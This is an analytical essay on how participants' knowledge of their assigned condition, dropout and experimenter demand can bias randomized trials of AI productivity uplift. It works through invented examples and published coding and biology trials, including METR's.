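After a trial, researchers can ask how much of the result came from what participants believed. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* that unblinding doesn't undo randomization. An open-label trial still gives a fair estimate of the effect of having AI and knowing it, compared with lacking AI and knowing that. It is harder to estimate what they call the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect that would remain if people in both arms had the same expectations. This is close to the technology effect, but it holds constant how well people expect to do rather than which tool they think they have.

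### Why comparing people by their guesses misleads

Looking only at people who guessed their condition wrongly can give very misleading results, and so can comparing people who made the same guess. The first approach is tempting because knowledge of the truth can't have influenced people who guessed wrongly.

Take the earlier example in which 100 people have a real assistant, 100 have a sham, and everyone guesses from how well the task went. Suppose that people score 70 if it went well and 40 if it didn't:

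| | Guessed "real" | Guessed "sham" | Average for the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real assistant | 60 people, scoring 70 | 40 people, scoring 40 | 58 |
| Sham assistant | 40 people, scoring 70 | 60 people, scoring 40 | 52 |

The real assistant adds 6 points, and people's beliefs about which assistant they had don't affect their scores because they formed those beliefs after finishing. But among people who guessed wrong, those with the real assistant scored 40 and those with the sham scored 70, so the real assistant appears to lower scores by 30 points. Among people who made the same guess, it appears to have no effect.

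Bias can arise even if nobody guesses from their results. Suppose half the people in each arm are skilled and would score 70 with the sham, while the others would score 40. The real assistant adds 6 points for everyone. Skilled people always recognize their tool, and the others always guess "real". The people who guess "real" are then everyone with the real assistant, who average 61, and the unskilled people with the sham, who average 40. Comparing these two groups gives an apparent effect of 21 points instead of 6.

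Statisticians call this *collider bias*. The assistant and the person's skill both affect the guess, so sorting people by their guesses creates a link between the two that randomization had prevented. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* raises the same objection to excluding people who fail attention checks, if the treatment could have affected their attention.

Splitting a trial's results by which treatment patients believed they had received is a mistake, because it can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Loewinger and colleagues showed this in a simulated trial where the treatment helped every patient. In 2024, a consultant to Lykos, the company behind MDMA-assisted therapy, presented results split this way to advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration. The estimated effect varied substantially between the groups.

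### The correct-guess-rate curve

Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, propose a more elaborate use of guesses. Their *correct-guess-rate curve* estimates what a trial would have found if participants had guessed correctly less often. It works as follows:

1. Sort the scores into four groups, according to what people had and what they guessed.
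2. Estimate the spread of scores in each group.
3. Draw simulated scores from these estimates, half from the two groups that guessed correctly and half from the two that guessed wrongly. Within each half, keep the original ratio between the two groups.
4. Calculate the treatment effect in the simulated data, then repeat the draw 100 times and average the results.
5. Repeat the process for other rates of correct guessing to get the rest of the curve.

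The researchers tested the method on simulated drug trials with 230 patients, 70% of whom correctly guessed their treatment because of side effects. When the drug had no effect but belief in it helped, an ordinary analysis found a significant effect in 78% of the trials, compared with 3% after adjustment. When the drug had a true effect of 3 points and belief provided a further benefit, the ordinary estimate averaged 5.7 points and the adjusted estimate averaged 3.0.

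These simulations assume that people guess from side effects and not from their results. In the table above, 60% of people guessed correctly. Reducing that to 50% would give both arms an average of 55, so the method would erase a real effect of 6 points. But if the assistant does nothing, 70% of people in each arm recognize their tool by its style, and believing they have the real assistant raises scores from 50 to 60, then the arms average 57 and 53, and the adjustment correctly removes the 4-point difference. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with the method alone, so they need other evidence about why people guessed as they did. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can hide a real effect if people guess from their improvement.

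They applied the curve to a trial of *microdosing*, taking very small amounts of psychedelics. Participants prepared their own opaque capsules, some of them empty, and guessed which kind they had taken. The researchers analysed 233 sets of answers, in which 72% of guesses were correct. The next table shows some of the effects before and after adjusting to a correct-guess rate of 50%.

| Outcome | Before | After |
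|---|---|---|
| Energy (self-rated) | 11.5 (p < 0.001) | 6.8 (p = 0.04) |
| Mood (self-rated) | 6.4 (p = 0.02) | 2.7 (p = 0.42) |
| Creativity (self-rated) | 6.4 (p = 0.01) | 2.0 (p = 0.48) |
| Depression (lower is better) | −1.2 (p = 0.04) | −1.1 (p = 0.10) |

Szigeti and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefits were probably false positives. This is plausible for mood and creativity, whose estimates fell by more than half, but less convincing for depression, whose estimate barely changed even though its p-value crossed the usual significance threshold.

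The researchers argue that participants guessed mostly from side effects, since 55% named bodily or perceptual sensations as their main clue, while 23% named psychological benefits. But these were recollections, and 23% is enough to cause some collider bias. The target of 50% is also questionable. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, the original report on the trial, states that participants knew there were three placebos for every microdose. Someone guessing at random in those proportions would be right 62% of the time, so lowering the rate to 50% could remove more than the effect of belief.

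The method also treats belief as yes or no and assumes that the effects of drug and belief add up. The simulated groups are no longer randomized. Loewinger and colleagues show that a related resampling method, from a 2024 paper by Szigeti and Heifets, can get the direction of an effect wrong.

One proposal is to measure everything that influences both expectations and results, then estimate the controlled direct effect with methods developed for non-randomized studies. In an AI trial, these influences would include participants' skill, their enthusiasm before assignment and their early successes with the tool. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how complete this list is, and the method needs a large sample.

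Methods based on guesses can't estimate the bias in an open-label trial, because nobody guesses wrongly. Expectations still vary within each arm, so Loewinger and colleagues' approach could work in principle, but only if researchers recorded the expectations at the right time.

### Bounds for unequal dropout

Dropout is easier to deal with, because researchers know how many results are missing and can calculate the highest and lowest effects those results would allow.

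In the earlier example of discouraged participants, all 50 people with a chatbot finished and averaged 60 points. Ten of the 50 control participants left, and the other 40 averaged 50 points. The measured uplift was 10 points, but it would have been 15 if everyone had stayed.

Horowitz and Manski's *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* develops bounds that require no assumptions about who left. In the simplest version, researchers fill in the most extreme scores possible. If the ten missing people would all have scored 0, the control average would be 40 and the uplift 20. If they would all have scored 100, the control average would be 60 and the uplift 0. The uplift for all participants therefore lies between 0 and 20 points, before allowing for sampling error.

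Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, gets narrower bounds with the trimming method that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their persuasion experiments. Since 80% of the control arm finished, researchers remove 20% of the chatbot arm, or ten people. Suppose the ten lowest scorers with the chatbot averaged 40 and the ten highest averaged 80:

- Without the ten lowest, the chatbot arm averages 65, and the uplift is 15.
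- Without the ten highest, it averages 55, and the uplift is 5.

These bounds of 5 to 15 apply only to people who would have finished in either arm. They also assume that anyone who would finish without the chatbot would also finish with it, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* calls a monotonicity restriction. This assumption fails if some people quit because the chatbot frustrates them.

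Trimming is especially useful for completion times, which have no natural maximum to fill in for missing values. In the Copilot trial described earlier, 35 of the 45 developers with Copilot finished, averaging 71 minutes, and 35 of the 50 without it finished, averaging 161 minutes. Lee's method would remove a tenth of the Copilot finishers. Even if the fastest tenth had taken no time, the others would have averaged only 79 minutes. If the monotonicity assumption holds, unequal dropout therefore can't explain the large gap among developers who would have finished either way.

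The bounds can also be too wide to show even the direction of the effect. In the invented example of abandoned programming tasks, AI shortened every task by 20%, but developers gave up on three of ten tasks when they couldn't use it. Trimming three of the ten AI tasks gives a range from 20% faster to 44% slower, which includes the true effect. None of these bounds cover people who stay in a trial but make less effort.

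### Varying what participants think researchers want

Researchers can run an experiment to bound the effect of participants' wish to please them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tell some participants that they expect them to do more than normal, and others that they expect them to do less. If these messages are stronger than any hints already in the study, and participants don't defy them, natural behaviour lies between the two groups' results.

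With invented numbers, an AI trial might find:

| | Told that researchers expect a low score | Told that researchers expect a high score |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 59 | 61 |
| Control arm | 43 | 46 |

These results are consistent with an uplift of between 13 points (59 − 46) and 18 points (61 − 43). The wish to please might have changed the size of the uplift, but it couldn't have produced all of it.

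Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found that such messages gave bounds about 0.13 standard deviations wide on average. The messages had almost no effect on unpaid effort in a simple task. Telling people more forcefully that they would be doing the researchers a favour widened the average to 0.6. Participants can therefore respond strongly when they are certain what researchers want, but ordinary studies rarely make this so explicit.

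The researchers also tested whether performance pay increased effort. The bounds from the milder messages were only about 11% as wide as the estimated effect of pay, and even the effect of the forceful messages was too small to account for it. Giving both groups the same message, so that they had similar beliefs about what the researchers wanted, changed the estimate by less than 10%.

It is too late to send messages to participants in a finished trial, but researchers could run a smaller follow-up on the same tasks. The follow-up would measure only the bias that comes from wanting to please the researchers. It could miss bias from participants who are disappointed at losing AI or determined to beat it, because they may not care what the researchers want. A short online task may also be a poor guide to a full day's work.

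### Outcomes that AI can't affect

Disappointment and rivalry should also affect work for which AI is useless. Epidemiologists detect this kind of problem with *negative controls*, outcomes that a treatment can't change but a suspected bias can. In a biology trial, both arms could spend ten minutes measuring out small volumes of water by hand, with all screens off. If the control arm did noticeably worse, its effort had probably dropped.

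Some finished trials contain rough versions of this test. In Active Site's laboratory trial, attendance was nearly equal in the two arms, which is evidence against widespread discouragement, although a person can turn up every day and still not try hard. Researchers could also check how completely participants filled in routine forms.

A difference on such a task wouldn't be enough to work out how many points to subtract from the main result, because effort may matter more for one task than another. The AI arm might also do better because using the chatbot had left people less tired.

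In METR's early-2025 trial, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks for which Becker and colleagues had labeled screen recordings. Comparing these tasks with the no-AI tasks would not isolate the effect of having permission to use AI, because the two sets of tasks are not alike. Developers chose when to skip AI, and probably skipped it on tasks where they thought it wouldn't help.

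### How large the bias would have to be

Researchers who can't measure a bias can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a result. The tipping points below are original calculations from the published estimates; the trials' researchers did not report them.

METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. For rivalry to explain the whole slowdown, developers would have had to finish the no-AI tasks in 16% less time than normal (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84). At the lower end of the 95% interval, a 2% slowdown, the reduction would have to be only about 2%.

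The biology figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. For discouragement to explain all of it, the control condition's odds of a right answer must have fallen to 1 ÷ 4.16 = 24% of normal, or 38% at the lower limit of 2.63. Control accuracy was about 5%, so normal accuracy would have been about 18%, or 12% at the lower limit. Accuracy must therefore have fallen to about 28% of normal, or 41% at the lower limit.

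| Result | Reaction that would explain it | Size needed to explain the estimate | Size needed at the end of the interval nearest to no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025: 19% slowdown | Rivalry speeds up no-AI work | 16% quicker than normal | 2% quicker |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers: 18% saving | Reluctance slows down no-AI work | 22% slower than normal | None, since the interval includes no effect |
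| Scale AI and SecureBio: odds ratio of 4.16 | Discouragement lowers control accuracy | 72% below normal | 59% below normal |

The sham-AI experiments described earlier found changes in performance of a few percent at most, and even their widest intervals extended only to about 11%. A 16% effect from rivalry would therefore be surprising, but a 2% effect would not. A small bias would be enough to make METR's result statistically insignificant, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is fragile.

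Several moderate biases could also add up. If rivalry made the no-AI work take 5% less time and overuse made the AI work take 5% more, together they would produce an apparent slowdown of 1.05 ÷ 0.95 − 1 = 10.5%, more than half of what METR found.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and it would take a much larger bias to hide a saving of that size. For it to appear as a 19% slowdown, they must have done the no-AI tasks in 0.76 ÷ 1.19 = 64% of the normal time. Even at the lower end of the interval, they must have taken 25% less time than normal. So the finding that AI helped much less than the developers expected is far more secure than the finding that it slowed them down.

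The biology result is harder to attribute to bias. Its odds ratio of 4.16 is roughly equivalent to 0.79 standard deviations, and the lower limit to 0.53. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, the milder messages gave bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. The forceful messages, which asked for a particular response as a favour, gave bounds averaging 0.6, but the control participants in the biology study received no request to do badly.

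Expert scores in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* provide a better check. The experts had the internet but no AI. On one virology test, they scored 0.222, while novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. If discouragement explained the whole gap between the novice groups, properly motivated novices without AI would have beaten experts using the same internet, which is implausible. The same reasoning applies to all three problem sets, of the four with expert scores, on which novices with AI outscored experts. The comparison is imperfect because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices often had longer. Discouragement may have inflated the uplift, but it is very unlikely to have produced all of it.

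Field evidence suggests that these biases could matter on longer tasks. In the Tanzanian experiment, farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested 23% less than farmers who had the same seed but didn't know it. That estimate was only borderline significant, but it is larger than the 16% that METR's result would require.

Active Site's laboratory trial has a different weakness, because rivalry in the control group could have hidden a benefit of AI. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. If AI had doubled the completion rate, only about two control participants would normally have finished, so unusual effort by three others could have hidden the doubling. Chance could also have hidden it.

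### What reanalyses have tested

METR has published the data from both of its coding trials, and several outsiders have reanalysed them. None has estimated how much knowing the condition changed the results.

For the late-2025 trial, TFD estimated savings of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks. The highest estimate for any developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing from the trial, and that those missing had savings near the top of this range. This raised the overall estimate from 6% to about 20%.

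That exercise concerns what people did before assignment, not how they behaved once they knew their assignment. A larger saving where developers expected one could mean that they forecast well or that they worked more slowly without the AI they had expected to use. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and didn't report how uncertain the estimates were.

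*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduces METR's early-2025 result almost exactly, with an estimated slowdown of 18.8% and an interval from 1.6% to 39.0%. Summarized differently, the same data show that developers spent 24% more hours when using AI. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on most tasks or on almost none. For the developers who returned in late 2025, the estimated saving is 18% by METR's method and 25% by another. These estimates differ in how they average the times, but all of them compare developers who knew their condition.

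*modelling variation in the metr uplift study* uses large collections of earlier trials to estimate how much results typically vary between studies, and applies that estimate to METR's trial. This can show how much one study's result might differ from the next, but not whether participants' knowledge of their assigned group caused the difference.

Pooling studies doesn't solve the problem either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized trials. If participants in most of those studies knew whether they had AI, pooling would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove any bias the studies shared.

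In biology, the reanalysis of Active Site's trial by SecureBio and RAND corrected how the original study had counted successful steps in the AI arm, but did not address what participants knew. Newman's commentary on METR's first trial comes closest to doing so, because it considered rivalry and compared developers by how they said they had used AI. But developers described their AI use after the trial, so grouping them by their answers can introduce the same kind of bias as grouping people by their guesses.

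METR's public data could support better tests. Before developers knew whether they could use AI on a task, they forecast how long it would take without AI. If losing AI discouraged them, they should have overrun these forecasts most on the no-AI tasks where they had expected AI to save the most time. Analysts would need to allow for forecasting errors, since a no-AI forecast that is too high makes the expected saving look larger and an overrun less likely.

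Another test would compare no-AI tasks that followed different runs of assignments. A simulated coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task, so some were denied it several times in a row. If disappointment builds up, their next no-AI task should have taken longer, relative to its forecast, than a no-AI task that followed a run of AI tasks. Analysts would have to use the order in which METR assigned the tasks, because developers chose the order in which they did them. The late-2025 trial is more promising for this test because it was larger, although abandoned tasks would complicate the comparison. If the records include those tasks and their assigned conditions, analysts could also calculate Lee's bounds.

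Neither trial measured how fast the developers worked before they joined, so the data can't directly show whether they did the no-AI tasks 16% faster than usual.
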